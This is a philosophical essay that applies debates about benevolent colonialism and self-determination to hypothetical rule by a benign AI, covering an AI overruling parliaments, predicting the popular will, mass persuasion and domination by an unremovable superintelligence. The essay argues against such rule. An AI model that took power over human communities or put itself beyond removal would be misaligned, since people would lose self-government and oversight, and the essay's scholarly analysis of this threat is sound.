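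Stilz answers with an imaginary case. In 2011 France supported the Libyans rebelling against their dictator, Muammar Qaddafi. Suppose it had instead overthrown him, then occupied and annexed Libya, as it annexed Algeria in 1830. France governs Libya justly and gives Libyans the same rights as everyone else in the enlarged French republic, including the vote. As individuals they have gained a real vote, which they lacked under Qaddafi. Stilz believes that they still have a claim to a country of their own. If they do, the lack of a vote cannot be the reason.

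Libyans in the combined state would have no less influence than Germans or Americans have at home. Each Libyan's vote might seem to count for little among so many French ones, since by her figures a Libyan would have 72 million fellow citizens there, against 6 million in an independent Libya. But one person's chance of changing the result is minute in either state.

A better objection is that nobody voted on the annexation itself. But suppose France first holds a single referendum across both countries, and the annexation passes with a majority made up almost entirely of people in France. Every Libyan has had a vote, yet the annexation seems no better. The natural complaint is that *Libya* should have decided separately. This is a claim on behalf of a group, and it does not follow from any individual's right to vote, because that right doesn't determine which group the individual should vote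 in.

The argument about the referendum is the most persuasive part of the case. The reaction to the annexation is less reliable, because readers who picture French troops taking over part of North Africa will find it hard to forget what happened in Algeria, even when told firmly that the troops behave well this time. The two historical cases that Stilz adds have the same weakness. The Irish had votes at Westminster, and in the 1950s France gave the vote to all adult Algerians, yet both peoples still wanted independence and most observers came to think them right. But neither people was judging a benevolent coloniser, since the Irish remembered a famine and France extended the vote in Algeria while its army was fighting a brutal war there.

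### Makers and takers

Stilz's own account begins from two interests that people have in their political institutions. As "takers" they want the benefits, such as safety, fair courts and roads. As "makers" they want institutions that they have created and keep going together. The benevolent coloniser satisfies them as takers, but Stilz thinks he may still fail them as makers. She also thinks the right to vote is only one part of what a maker wants.

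A state, in her view, is not a machine separate from the people who live in it. It works because millions of them obey its laws, pay their taxes, report crimes and serve on its juries, and because each does so partly in the expectation that the others will too. They may do this willingly, as their share of a common undertaking, or because they are afraid. She calls the willing attitude affirmation, and sets two conditions for it to support a state's claim to rule:

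1. *Minimal justice.* The state protects a set of basic rights, including security, subsistence and the freedom to form and express political opinions.
2. *Subjective legitimacy.* Citizens, by and large, do affirm their political cooperation with one another.

The conditions work together, since praise for a government means little if people would go to prison for withholding it. They don't require full democracy or every citizen's agreement. Stilz believes a convinced anarchist cannot veto the state, because everyone has a duty to help sustain some minimally just state, and scattered individuals could not form one of their own anyway.

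Part of the case for affirmation is that rulers without it have to use more force, and that even the minority who would like the foreigners to stay benefit when the riots stop. She also claims that affirmation has intrinsic value, though here her examples are more useful than her theory. Albert Einstein reportedly compared his allegiance to a government with his relationship to a life insurance company. Someone with that attitude loses nothing if an equally just foreign state takes over, just as a tourist in Brazil would hardly care if Argentina annexed the country and enforced its own fair laws. Brazilians would care, because they had built the state that disappeared.

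A smaller example gives the strongest support for step 4 of the objection. Stilz writes that she often disagrees with her university colleagues about whom to hire, but would feel disrespected if the dean overruled their joint decision, even if the dean appointed the candidate she had wanted. She would think the result better and no one would have suffered violence, but she would still have something to complain about. Unlike benevolent annexation, this is also a situation many people know from experience.

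Because the examples depend on how people feel about their institutions, she accepts that the objections to a reformed empire would be much weaker if most people were like Einstein. She expects that they are not, and that even citizens who never go to a meeting would protest loudly if a kindly neighbouring state annexed them.

This account explains why good government so often failed to reconcile colonised peoples to their rulers. Stilz compares them to a wife whose alcoholic husband is now sober, loving and sorry, but who may reasonably no longer want the marriage. Similarly, better government in late nineteenth-century Ireland could not undo what had come before. Such peoples have a strong claim to separate, provided they have their own representative organisations and could run a minimally just state. Scots or Quebecers who have become alienated without such a history have a weaker claim.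 These claims are pro tanto, so the danger of civil war or new oppression can outweigh them.

The account also implies that foreign rule can stop being wrong. In 1893 American planters overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy and imprisoned the queen, and five years later the United States annexed the islands. A nationalist movement tried to restore the monarchy. Over the following decades the planters lost their political power and discrimination gradually declined. When the islands voted on statehood, 93 per cent were in favour. Stilz takes this as evidence that Hawaiians had come to affirm their membership of the United States, which removed the reason for restoring independence. The vote is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests, because the ballot did not offer independence. Still, on this account, if a benevolent coloniser's subjects freely come to value the political community he has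 brought them into, they no longer have this complaint against him.

Stilz gives minimal justice priority, so she allows foreign rule to continue provisionally, even without the people's affirmation, if the coloniser's departure would let one part of the population oppress another. Mill would have approved of this exception, but unlike him, Stilz wants an impartial international body, never the coloniser, to judge whether the people are ready to govern themselves. Her exception is still hard to reconcile with the broad reading of Resolution 1514, under which no assessment of readiness can justify continued foreign rule.

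Dawn Chan's (2024) thesis on this argument, *Critical Inquiry of Anna Stilz's Account of Decolonization*, raises two doubts about the intrinsic value of affirmation. The first is that people can wholeheartedly affirm immoral things, so treating affirmation as intrinsically valuable would count too much as valuable. The condition of minimal justice deals with many such cases, but it only limits when affirmation counts and does not explain why affirmation would be good in itself. The second doubt is that people's interest in governing themselves may show only that self-government is a means to other goods. The dean case does not entirely remove this doubt, because a dean who overrules one good decision may overrule others later.

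### A better husband

Ypi argues that the wrong of colonialism lies in the terms on which people come to share a political association, not in how they feel about it. Drawing on Immanuel Kant's criticism of European trading companies, she argues that people who set up common institutions must do so as equals, each with a say in the rules. Colonisers violated this requirement by imposing the association without agreement and, usually, by giving the colonised an inferior place within it. A benevolent coloniser might correct the inferior place by granting equal votes, but the association would still have begun with one side deciding for both.

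She illustrates this with a forced marriage. A woman's parents have married her to a man who drinks, ignores her and rules the household harshly. They come to regret it, and force her to leave him for a second husband who is richer, more handsome and better mannered. The second husband is an improvement, and in some circumstances it may be right to end the first marriage in this way. But the parents have again decided whom she will live with, and on what terms, without asking her. In Libya's case, France would correspond to the second husband.

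Like Stilz, Ypi thinks that such a wrong can end. The Caribbean islands of Guadeloupe and Martinique were once French colonies but are now part of France, and their inhabitants are full citizens who elect members of both houses of the French parliament. Ypi sees no continuing injustice there. By contrast, she thinks a formally independent African state that still depends on France in most economic and political matters remains in a colonial relationship. Her test is whether people have an equal part in making the rules, whereas Stilz would ask whether they affirm the association. A governor whom people adored but could not vote out would therefore fail Ypi's test.

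Hardly anyone has agreed to live under their own state either, which is a difficulty for Ypi. She replies that citizens are like children in a family, who did not choose it but grow up to take charge of the household. She likens colonial rule to a forced marriage, which puts one person in another's power.

Valentini does not think this reply can work. In *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, she imagines Sweden peacefully taking over Canada without asking, then governing it justly and giving Canadians equal rights to take part in decisions. Many people would feel that Sweden had done something wrong. The proposed explanation is that the Canadians did not consent, and Valentini asks whose consent was missing.

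If the missing consent was that of each individual Canadian, the explanation would also make ordinary policing and government wrong. A policeman who stops an assault does not have the attacker's consent, and most Swedes never consented to the government of Sweden. Requiring laws to follow the will of the people who live under them does not solve this, because democracies regularly outvote their minorities. If the missing consent was instead that of Canada as a collective agent, then the consent of other states should matter too, including tyrannical ones, and a takeover would wrong a tyranny even if its subjects welcomed it. Valentini rejects this because she thinks groups matter morally only in so far as they serve their members' legitimate interests. One could limit the objection to takeovers of reasonably just collectives, but then taking over an unjust one would not involve this wrong,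 and Ypi insists that it would.

Valentini suggests that the feeling about Canada may be a "false positive". Real takeovers are violent and greedy, so people may have learned to condemn all takeovers, even a harmless one in a philosopher's example. Alternatively, the feeling may be right, perhaps because Canadians have the maker's interest that Stilz describes, or an interest in not being treated with disrespect. A visitor who jumps a queue in Britain or tips in Japan shows disrespect by ignoring a rule that people there accept, and Sweden would likewise be ignoring the accepted rules in Canada's constitution. But both interests protect only reasonably just communities. Valentini argues that many societies that Europeans colonised were not reasonably just, and neither were the colonisers. So most real colonisation, though monstrous for other reasons, did not involve this particular wrong.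 Moore (2016) therefore classes her view as one on which colonialism was only contingently unjust.

The last step is a weak criticism of Stilz, who objects to continuing rule rather than to the original conquest. Knowing whether a West African kingdom was just when the French arrived doesn't much help us judge whether its people's grandchildren could have run a just state in 1950. If they could have, they had a maker's interest in doing so. The conclusion also damages the objection from self-determination less than it seems to. Valentini denies that any procedural wrong is peculiar to colonialism, but she remains sympathetic to the idea that taking over a reasonably just community without its agreement can be wrong in itself. An AI that replaced working democracies against their will would be taking over communities in this way.

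Her suggestion of a false positive is more troubling, because no description of a harmless takeover can rule it out. The best response is to consider more familiar cases. People resent a dean who overrules a fair vote, or parents who choose a nice husband for their daughter, and they have seen enough well-meant interference to judge it on its own terms. These reactions are unlikely to be left over from a fear of conquest. But they concern small groups and individuals, and extending them to a whole country requires a further argument.

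### Who the people were

The argument about Libya assumed that Libyans were the right group to decide. Miller, in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination*, asks what entitles philosophers such as Stilz and the legal theorist Jeremy Waldron to make that assumption. Stilz and Waldron both avoid defining a people by its culture. Waldron thinks a people consists of those who live near one another in a territory and therefore need common laws to settle their disputes. His examples of denied self-determination include Mozambique under Portugal and Ireland under the United Kingdom.

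Critics of colonial rule must still explain why Mozambique was a territory of its own and not an outlying district of Portugal. Miller says distance across the sea cannot be the reason, since Athens rightly governs Crete. Critics could point to the absence of democracy in Mozambique, but Ireland was represented at Westminster, with 105 of the 707 seats in 1918, and every English region was also in a minority there. Waldron answers that an empire could impose a good legal system, "but not in a respectful way", because the local people may have their own perspective on their disputes. Miller wonders what perspective people share just by living close together. After independence, a local majority may impose its will on a minority, and it is not obvious why that treats the minority with more respect than the empire did.

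Stilz instead identifies a people by its members' willing cooperation. Miller thinks this creates the opposite problem. If a people is whoever affirms a common political project, any geographically concentrated group that is tired of its government can declare itself a people and leave. He calls this "a recipe for political fragmentation". The theorist therefore faces a dilemma between defining a people as a nation, with a shared history and usually its own language and customs, and defining it as whoever happens to endorse the regime.

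He prefers to base the claim to self-government on nationhood. He argues that the Irish were entitled to govern themselves because they had a widely shared and explicitly anti-British identity, which votes at Westminster did nothing to satisfy. He doubts that distinctive political values could justify self-government in the same way. Norwegians and Swedes probably held much the same values when they separated in 1905, and surveys find little difference in these values between the Scots and the northern English.

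Miller overstates the dilemma. Stilz requires a group to have a territory, representative institutions, the ability to protect rights, and majorities for independence that persist over several high-turnout votes. A province that merely resents this year's taxes would not qualify. She can also point to India, Belgium and Canada, whose citizens cooperate politically without sharing one national culture. She cannot guarantee that alienated groups will be few, but some readers will regard that as a fault in the world rather than in her theory. Miller also believes that colonialism is unjust in itself, even when the coloniser is benevolent, and he asks which group it wrongs. If he is right that only nations qualify, Ireland clearly does, but it is harder to argue that humankind as a whole does.

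### Whether to imagine him at all

In *The irrelevance of benevolence*, Chan and Bagg object to philosophers imagining good despots and good colonisers to show that self-rule must have intrinsic value. These philosophers do so because defending self-rule by its results seems fragile, since that defence would fail if a foreigner ever governed well. Chan and Bagg reply that this hardly ever matters, because foreign rule has been strongly linked to abuse throughout history. They think the appeal to intrinsic value is also fragile, because it relies on values such as individual autonomy, which not every culture endorses, while nearly everyone objects to poverty and repression.

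They also think the example does harm. It draws attention away from what colonisers actually did, and concedes to their apologists a benevolence that the colonisers never had. In their view, philosophers should refuse to imagine away the violence of empire, just as nobody should concede the claims of "scientific racism" for the sake of argument, even to defend equality. The example also implies that people who fought against empire because of hunger, dispossession or massacre had the wrong reasons. Naoroji, who complained about the drain of Indian wealth, would be one of them. Other work by Shuk Ying Chan supports the historical part of this argument. In an interview for Review of Democracy (2026), she describes how Nkrumah, Jawaharlal Nehru and others often treated the nation-state as a means of achieving equality between peoples.

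The obvious reply is that one can suppose something without asserting it. Asking whether a thief must return a bicycle he has carefully repaired does not imply that thieves repair bicycles. Similarly, *On Relational Injustice* argues that colonialism was wrong even if it brought more benefits than harms, without taking a position on whether it did. The comparison with scientific racism undermines Chan and Bagg's objection. Someone who says that rights do not depend on intelligence concedes nothing about which groups are intelligent, and has a firmer defence of equality than someone whose case depends on the results of intelligence tests.

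The question also matters in practice. Weltman notes that some people still wish to defend "civilising" colonialism, in principle or in practice, and Ypi warns that an account of colonialism's wrong based only on brutality would "leave unchallenged more subtle forms of it". Hunger and massacre gave the victims of empire ample reason to rebel, and identifying a further reason does not weaken those reasons. Stilz says explicitly that a people's claim is weightier when it has several grounds.

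This answers the charge of conceding too much. The charge of neglect is about proportion, and it has some force, because the literature discusses invented cases such as a Swedish occupation of Canada more often than real ones such as Belgian rule in the Congo. Chan and Bagg may well be right that the robust link between foreign rule and abuse is enough to condemn actual empires. But that link is a generalisation about human rulers, and the example of a benevolent coloniser is useful precisely when someone proposes a ruler to whom the generalisation might not apply.

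Their point about culture is harder to dismiss. Stipulating that colonial rule is free of abuses isolates a value only if people would still object to it, and the evidence that they would consists mostly of philosophers' reports of their own reactions and predictions about everyone else's. Stilz says that how many people share Einstein's attitude is an empirical question. If most inhabitants of a well-run colony shared it, she would have to withdraw much of the complaint she makes on their behalf.

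## What makes a people the author of its own affairs

A university department can decide whom to hire at a meeting that everyone attends. Anyone who complains on a country's behalf that its decisions have been taken away has to explain how millions of people who never meet can decide anything, and in what sense the result belongs to each of them.

### How a group can act

On one account, a group acts through shared intentions. *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* (Lovett and Zuehl, 2022) illustrates this with two people who paint a house blue. Each aims for them to paint it together. Each plans to do part of the work, and their plans fit together, with one painting the front and back, say, and the other the sides. Each will do their part only if they expect the other to do the same. When these attitudes lead to a blue house in the normal way, the two are its joint authors, even if neither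 wanted to paint a house alone. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. *Shared intentions, public reason, and political autonomy* (Neufeld, 2019) applies an amended version to citizens, whom it describes as a "civic people".

A group can also act through a procedure that combines its members' inputs into one decision, without its members needing to share any intention about the outcome. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that even majority voting can lead a group to do something that none of its members intends. Suppose a council of three will build a sea wall only if the sea threatens the town, a wall would hold and the town can afford one. It votes on each question separately, and the answers determine whether it builds.

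| | The sea is a threat | A wall would hold | The town can pay | Build the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brook | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carr | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Council | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The council builds the wall even though all three councillors oppose it. The decision still belongs to the council, because it follows from the members' votes by a rule they accept.

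In *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, Renzo (2019) doesn't choose between these accounts. On both, a political community acts only because its members vote, pay taxes and cooperate with officials as part of a common undertaking, and neither requires a national soul. People who aren't committed to deciding things together with their fellow citizens are not members in his sense, even if they hold the country's passport. Like Einstein in Stilz's example, they would lose no share in self-determination if a foreign power took over.

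To explain why such a share is valuable, Renzo describes how he and his wife bring up their children by deciding things together. If an outsider forced a decision on them, he would have a complaint even if the couple had disagreed and the outsider had imposed the option Renzo preferred, because he wants the decision to be the family's. This resembles the case of the dean who bypasses the department to appoint a professor's favourite candidate, but Renzo adds an explanation. People have an interest in shaping their own lives, which they do partly alone and partly with others, so wronging the group also wrongs its members. This is his answer to Valentini's question about whom a peaceful Swedish takeover of Canada would wrong.

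### Coma and hypnosis

A group can act without being the author of what it does. Renzo illustrates this by comparing a man in a coma with a man under hypnosis. The man in a coma cannot deliberate or act, so he fails what Renzo calls the agency condition. The hypnotized man meets that condition because he acts intentionally, but he fails the authorship condition because his decisions reflect the hypnotist's orders.

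Colonised peoples were usually in the position of the hypnotised man. They kept their institutions going by obeying the laws and paying the taxes, however unwillingly, but outsiders made the laws. Forcible annexation is more like the coma, because the annexed community loses the institutions through which it acted, and its members can now act only as part of another state. Benign AI rule could take either form. An AI might keep the world's parliaments and overrule them when it saw fit, or it might abolish them and deal with each person directly, in which case there would soon be no peoples left to run their own affairs.

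Indirect rule is a harder case, because the colonial power left some decisions to local rulers. In 1926 the governor of Tanganyika, Donald Cameron, set up a system of native authorities. He hoped it would give people a form of local government they understood, but this proved unrealistic. Renzo thinks the system would have wronged the people of Tanganyika even if it had worked as Cameron intended. He compares it to a hypnotist who controls only part of someone's deliberation. That person is no longer the "sole author" of the resulting decisions, because the hypnotist is an author too. Similarly, a law that exists partly because foreign administrators used their legal powers reflects the will of those administrators. A people is the author of a law only if all the inputs to it come from the people's own members.

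The comparison with hypnosis is imperfect. A hypnotist bypasses a person's reasoning, whereas a district officer who vetoes a chief's decision leaves the chief's reasoning intact, and the chief knows what has happened. The chief is more like a man who needs his guardian's signature on every cheque, because he makes his own decisions but needs someone else's approval to carry them out. An AI would resemble the district officer if it vetoed a town's plan, and the hypnotist if it influenced the residents until they shared its aims.

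Renzo also distinguishes colonial rule from secret control. A foreign state that rigs elections or blackmails ministers also takes away a people's authorship of its affairs, but it has no recognised right to do so. A colonial power claims that right, and so treats its subjects as if it owed them no apology or compensation. Benign AI rule would resemble colonial rule in this respect if the law recognised the AI as the ruler.

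Many colonised peoples had lived under local tyrants, so one might ask what authorship they had to lose. Renzo replies that a hypnotist who takes over from another still wrongs the person under the spell. This seems right about the claim to authorship, which people keep even while someone violates it. But Renzo also treats home-grown tyranny as a malfunction inside the community, whose decisions still belong to it. Lovett and Zuehl more plausibly call Saddam Hussein the sole author of Iraq's invasion of Iran. Ordinary Iraqis had no part in that decision, and an AI that replaced such a dictator would not take away any authorship they actually had.

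### Creditors and allies

If every input must come from members, few states author much of what they do. A government that needs a loan to avoid default may cut pensions because the lender insists. A member of a military alliance may buy tanks to meet a target its allies want. In both cases the policy partly reflects what foreigners want.

Renzo answers with the example of an employee who opens the safe at work. If she does it because a robber has threatened to kill her children, the threat has changed her options, but the choice is still hers, and other people can ask whether she chose rightly. If she does it under hypnosis, she has made no choice that anyone could praise or blame. An embargo or a desperately needed loan is like the robber's threat. It changes what it is sensible for a country to do, but its voters or their leaders still decide whether to give in, so the decision is their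 own even though it is coerced.

By this distinction between pressure and control, most debtors and allies have authorship of their own affairs, but the test may be too lenient. Lovett and Zuehl think that authorship also requires decent alternatives. Someone who must either become an engineer or be shot is hardly the author of his career. In their political example, a country elects a right-wing party, but if it had elected the Communists, a foreign power would have staged a coup and installed the right. Nobody interfered with the vote, yet they regard the people's authorship as impaired. The same reasoning would apply to a guardian AI that was ready to reverse bad choices, even if it never had to. On their view, a country whose lender leaves it only one affordable budget still makes a decision but has little authorship over that budget.

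In another respect the requirement is too strict. Suppose the lender demands that its own official sit in the finance ministry, with the power to strike out any line of the budget. By Renzo's standard the country is no longer the author of its budget, and that seems right. But suppose a country in a trade bloc must adopt a rule on food labels because the other members voted for it. Foreigners have again used legal powers to shape its law, yet hardly anyone would call this a mild form of colonial rule. The country chose to join, votes on the same terms as the other members and can leave.

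The best fix is to treat authorship as a matter of degree. Renzo partly does this when he says conduct is more or less "heteronomous", or governed from outside, depending on how pervasive the interference is. A people that accepts outside input on food labels, and can withdraw, has lost very little authorship. This more lenient standard doesn't help the case for benign AI rule, because the AI may decide any matter and nobody can withdraw.

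### One vote among millions

A person is the author of her career and marriage because she controls them. Even in an independent democracy, no ordinary citizen controls the law in this way, because a single vote almost never changes who wins. Niko Kolodny presses this point in *Rule Over None* (2014), which argues that democracy has intrinsic value for a different reason, namely that it avoids social hierarchy. Stilz's *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) gives the example of a large group of friends at a restaurant. A diner who orders her own meal is more autonomous than one whose friends take a majority vote on what she will eat. If a share in a vote is worth so little, benign AI rule would take almost nothing from each citizen.

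One could reply that the people as a whole has control, even though no individual does. Lovett and Zuehl reject this reply. A group's will can differ from the will of every member, as it does in the sea-wall council, and it is then mysterious how the group's autonomy could be good for the members. It is not obvious what Ames gains from the freedom of a council that builds a wall he opposes.

They turn instead to joint authorship. The clarinettist in a jazz quartet does not control the performance but is one of its authors, and the same is true of a player in a large orchestra. For a political case, they imagine that many Democratic voters in 1932 aimed to create social security together, planned to vote for Franklin Roosevelt to achieve this, and were disposed to do so if they expected enough others to join them. These voters would have shared an intention. If that intention led, through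 the elections of 1932 and 1934, to the creation of Social Security in 1935, the voters were among its authors. No single vote decided either election, but a vote can contribute to a result without deciding it, much as each atom in a thrown brick contributes to breaking a window.

Lovett and Zuehl deny that authorship shrinks in proportion to individual influence, so someone with one vote in 300 million can have more than a negligible amount of it. They require each author to have had some influence, but beyond that minimum they measure authorship by how much effect the shared intention had. An intention can have a large effect because millions of people share it.

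This answer seems too broad. If joint influence is enough, a woman loses nothing when her fellow citizens hold a referendum on whom she will marry. Lovett and Zuehl reply that she would often be outvoted, and that even when the majority agreed with her, it might easily have disagreed, whereas choosing for herself makes her authorship secure. But even if the voters were certain to pick the man she wanted, they would still be deciding something that was hers to decide. The better reply is that a marriage is one person's to accept or refuse, but nobody could choose a country's tax system alone without ruling everyone else. When people can settle a matter only together, a share in the decision may be as much authorship as each of them can have.

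Lovett and Zuehl accept that people on the losing side of a vote have less authorship. But they point out that this year's losers may have helped pass many of the laws still in force, and that people can agree on a policy's general character while disagreeing about its details. British voters who disagree about whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service may still be joint authors of its existence. A permanent minority has much less authorship, and would take little comfort from being told that it shares in self-government.

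It is harder to know whether real voters have the shared intentions that the account requires. The example of the Democrats of 1932 is partly imaginary, and many people vote out of habit or loyalty, whatever they expect others to do. Lovett (2020) adds that if citizens are as ignorant and malleable as many political scientists think, they don't know what their political choices will lead to and lack the independence that authorship needs. A voter can be an author without individual control, but how much authorship benign AI rule would destroy depends on the democracy it replaced.

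Stilz thinks that self-determination doesn't strictly require voting. Citizens who freely affirm their common institutions might agree that a monarch is especially good at interpreting their shared commitments, and leave daily decisions to him. She considers them as self-determining as the citizens of a democracy, so long as his decisions are reasonable elaborations of those commitments and they have some way to revoke his authority. Lovett and Zuehl are stricter. They think that villagers who could easily remove their elders have authorship over being ruled by elders, but not over what the elders decide. The disagreement would matter a good deal for a popular AI that people could dismiss, but an AI that nobody can dismiss fails both tests.

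### An AI that gets the people's will right

A defender of AI rule might propose an AI that enacts exactly what the people would have decided. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) discusses Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955), in which a supercomputer called Multivac briefly interviews one "voter of the year" and then works out who should run the country. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes a real project along similar lines, which used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to train language models to predict individuals' political preferences. The models were meant to stand in for those people in collective decisions. Suppose a superintelligent successor never got a prediction wrong.

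Authorship requires an actual causal link between what people want and what happens, not just a match between the two. If an AI concludes from the tides and the costs that a town should move, the residents' will has had no effect, even if they would have voted to move. Lovett and Zuehl make the same point about legislatures chosen by lot. They accept that such a chamber might pass the laws citizens would support if they were better informed, but call this connection "immaterial" because it is only hypothetical.

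The predictor is a harder case because it does provide a causal link. It moves the town *because* the residents would have chosen to move, and it would have built the wall if they had held different views. Lovett and Zuehl say only that people "may not" be authors when a third party constantly arranges the world to fulfil their intentions. They admit that the right kind of causal connection is hard to define.

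A tenant with a thermostat controls the temperature of her flat. Suppose instead that she has no thermostat, but her landlord always knows how warm she would like to be and sets the boiler accordingly. The flat is just as comfortable, and her preferences still explain the temperature, but only because the landlord chooses to follow them. If he decides that she ought to save fuel, she will be cold. Likewise, under the predictor, the people's will determines what the law says only because the AI chooses to follow it.

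Engineers might try to remove this difference by building an AI that could not depart from its predictions. If it predicts and enacts what people would choose today, before any debate, it is an extremely accurate opinion poll. Lazar and Manuali object that this treats preferences as fixed. People change their minds when they meet opponents and see a question from the other side, and political visionaries sometimes think of proposals that nobody had considered. If the AI instead enacts what people would choose after a long debate, it may impose a law that most of them now oppose, because of arguments they have never heard.

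On either version, the people have preferences but have made no decision. They have not formed a shared intention, since nobody has planned anything with anybody else. They would still have made no decision if the defender called the AI itself a decision procedure, with their attitudes as its inputs. Having an opinion that software detects is not an action, unlike casting a vote that one knows will count.

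Revel and Pénigaud raise a more basic doubt about whether there is a popular will for the AI to detect. In their example, seven voters rank three candidates. Four prefer A to B to C, two prefer B to C to A, and one prefers C to B to A. If the candidate with the most first places wins, A is elected. If voters instead give two points to their first choice and one to their second, B beats A by nine points to eight. Both rules are defensible, and the rankings are the same under each. This is a good reason to distrust an AI that claims to know what the people want in general. It is a weaker objection to one that predicts the result under a country's existing electoral rules, because those rules settle whether A or B wins. But somebody must have chosen those rules, and an AI that chose them would have made a political decision of its own.

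Revel and Pénigaud do see a use for such systems. They propose "AI Reflectors", which would invite people to explain their views in their own words, prompt them to think further, and summarise where they agree and where they cannot. The summaries would be "compasses" that help a population understand itself. Revel and Pénigaud compare this process with a citizens' assembly, whose members deliberate face to face, become a group with a common purpose and take responsibility for their proposals. An AI's summary describes a collective judgement that no collective agent has made.

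Revel and Pénigaud oppose giving binding force to AI summaries of what citizens want. Any voter can understand how one person gets one vote, but nobody can see how a language model weighs what each person wrote. And no one can hold a model to account if it will produce a plausible justification for whatever it has done. These objections partly concern the language models of 2025, and a superintelligence might explain itself clearly and consistently, but their argument about dissent would still apply. Every government claims to represent the people, and its opponents can answer that it doesn't. If a ruler supposedly embodied the people's will, its opponents would seem to be opposing themselves. Revel and Pénigaud therefore think a supposedly perfect match between a ruler and the people's will is more dangerous than a poor one. A citizen who reads an AI's summary of what the country wants can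 say that it is mistaken, or that she and her neighbours have changed their minds. If the summary is already law and no vote can alter it, saying so achieves nothing unless the AI agrees.

### From adviser to ruler

An AI that only advises leaves a people with the most authorship. The coastal town would receive the tide tables and the costs, hold its meeting and vote. Lovett and Zuehl think self-government requires citizens to be informed and reasonably rational, so good advice might even increase the residents' authorship. Even if the residents followed the advice every time, they would keep their authorship as long as they understood the reasons and could have refused.

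An adviser that can persuade anybody of anything is dangerous because it could determine election results without abolishing elections. One test, based on a contrast Renzo draws, is whether the adviser engages people's reason or bypasses it, but this would be hard to apply to an adviser whose arguments were always sound and always won. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions and use them where citizens inform themselves and argue with one another. This leaves voting to people but does not limit how much the models can persuade them.

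In the next case, an AI serves as the executive under a human legislature. The town's elected council decides to move the town inland and sets the budget, and the AI chooses the site, allocates the houses and hires the builders. The residents author the general policy but few of its details, roughly as they do under an ordinary civil service. How much authorship they keep depends on how much the council decides. A law requiring the AI to "promote the welfare of the residents" would leave nearly every decision to the AI. The AI is also truly an executive only if the council can overrule and dismiss it.

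A predictor of the popular will ranks well below the executive, because under it nobody decides anything, even in outline. It still ranks above a full ruler, because the residents would get the wall if they came to prefer it, although they could not insist on it. Their position would be much better if each prediction had to pass a referendum before it took effect, but the predictor would then be an adviser.

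Residents have the least authorship under a full ruler, which treats their wishes as one consideration among others, such as the tides and the price of land. They may influence the outcome, as the people of Tanganyika would have under Cameron's scheme if it had worked, but Cameron also intended local authorities to run some things themselves. Lovett and Zuehl imagine a purer case, in which a country considers replacing its legislature with an algorithm, supplied by a reliable deity, that turns a description of society into perfectly just laws. They concede that a gravely unjust society would have weighty reasons to make the change, but they think it would lose something of value. If its citizens voted for the algorithm, they would author that decision but none of the laws that followed.

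## How the objection differs from complaints about domination, inferior status and lost personal freedom

A resident of the coastal town may object that the AI could ruin her life whenever it chose, that it ranks above her, that it orders her about, or that her town no longer decides anything for itself. Only the last of these is the objection from collective self-determination. If it were just a rewording of one of the others, whatever answered that complaint would answer this one too.

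In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar similarly distinguishes three presumptive objections to some people having power over others, based on individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination. Power threatens freedom because the powerful can interfere in other people's choices. It threatens equality because it runs in one direction, however kindly the stronger party behaves. It threatens self-determination when the rules of a shared life don't express the will of the group that lives by them. Lazar requires that power serve justified ends ("what"), follow proper procedures ("how") and be exercised by those with the authority to do so ("who"). A benevolent AI that gave everyone a fair hearing could do well on "what" and fairly well on "how", so the objection from self-determination mainly concerns "who".

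### Domination

The comparison of colonial rule with slavery relied on the idea that a kind master is still a master. Republican philosophers, named after the Roman republic and not any modern party, build their account of freedom on the same idea. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) writes that a person is dominated in a choice when another agent can interfere in it at will, or more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or lying about it. In his example, an employer could sack a worker for speaking about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. Pettit thinks she has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks only with the employer's permission.

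Domination is most serious when it affects basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs. Pettit thinks people are secure enough in these liberties if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A person can be dominated for years without knowing it, and the dominator doesn't have to be human. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve its goals in changing circumstances, guided by its representations of them. The AI that moved the town would easily meet this standard.

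Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the republican view to superintelligence. He starts from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if people were lucky, the computers might keep them as pets. Many researchers have since worried about how to make such machines friendly. Sparrow replies that a dog with a kind owner and the run of the house is still a pet. Likewise, he argues, a dictator who interferes only for people's good is still a dictator. This is because power is compatible with freedom only when those subject to it can challenge it and, in the last resort, overthrow it, which people could not do to a superintelligence.

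Kolodny, who values democracy for avoiding social hierarchy, argues that on this definition nobody could ever escape domination. Any large enough group of strangers could gang up on you if they all wanted to, and no state could rule that out. Pettit answers that Kolodny confuses the possibility that strangers will form a group with power over you with an existing agent's ability to interfere with you. Until the group forms, no such agent exists. The worker's employer already has this power, so she has reason to object even if he is very unlikely to use it. Benign AI rule is a clear case of domination on this point, because the AI already exists and knows it has the power to interfere.

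Sparrow also considers an AI that is guaranteed never to turn on humanity, because it will never want to. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but concludes that the AI would still dominate people, since it could harm them if it wanted to. People would be free only if the AI *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He wonders whether a machine with such hardwired limits would count as an agent, and doubts that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence.

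"Never will" is hard to separate from "cannot". A devoted mother has the means to poison her son's dinner, but people naturally say that she couldn't do it, and nobody thinks the boy eats by her permission. Pettit himself accepts that social norms and the fear of ostracism may stop the rich from using some of their powers against the poor. These pressures work through the motives of the rich, so it is not obvious why motives that could never change would give less security. The best republican answer is that neighbours supply the social pressure and can increase it, whereas the AI's subjects can do nothing to keep the AI kind.

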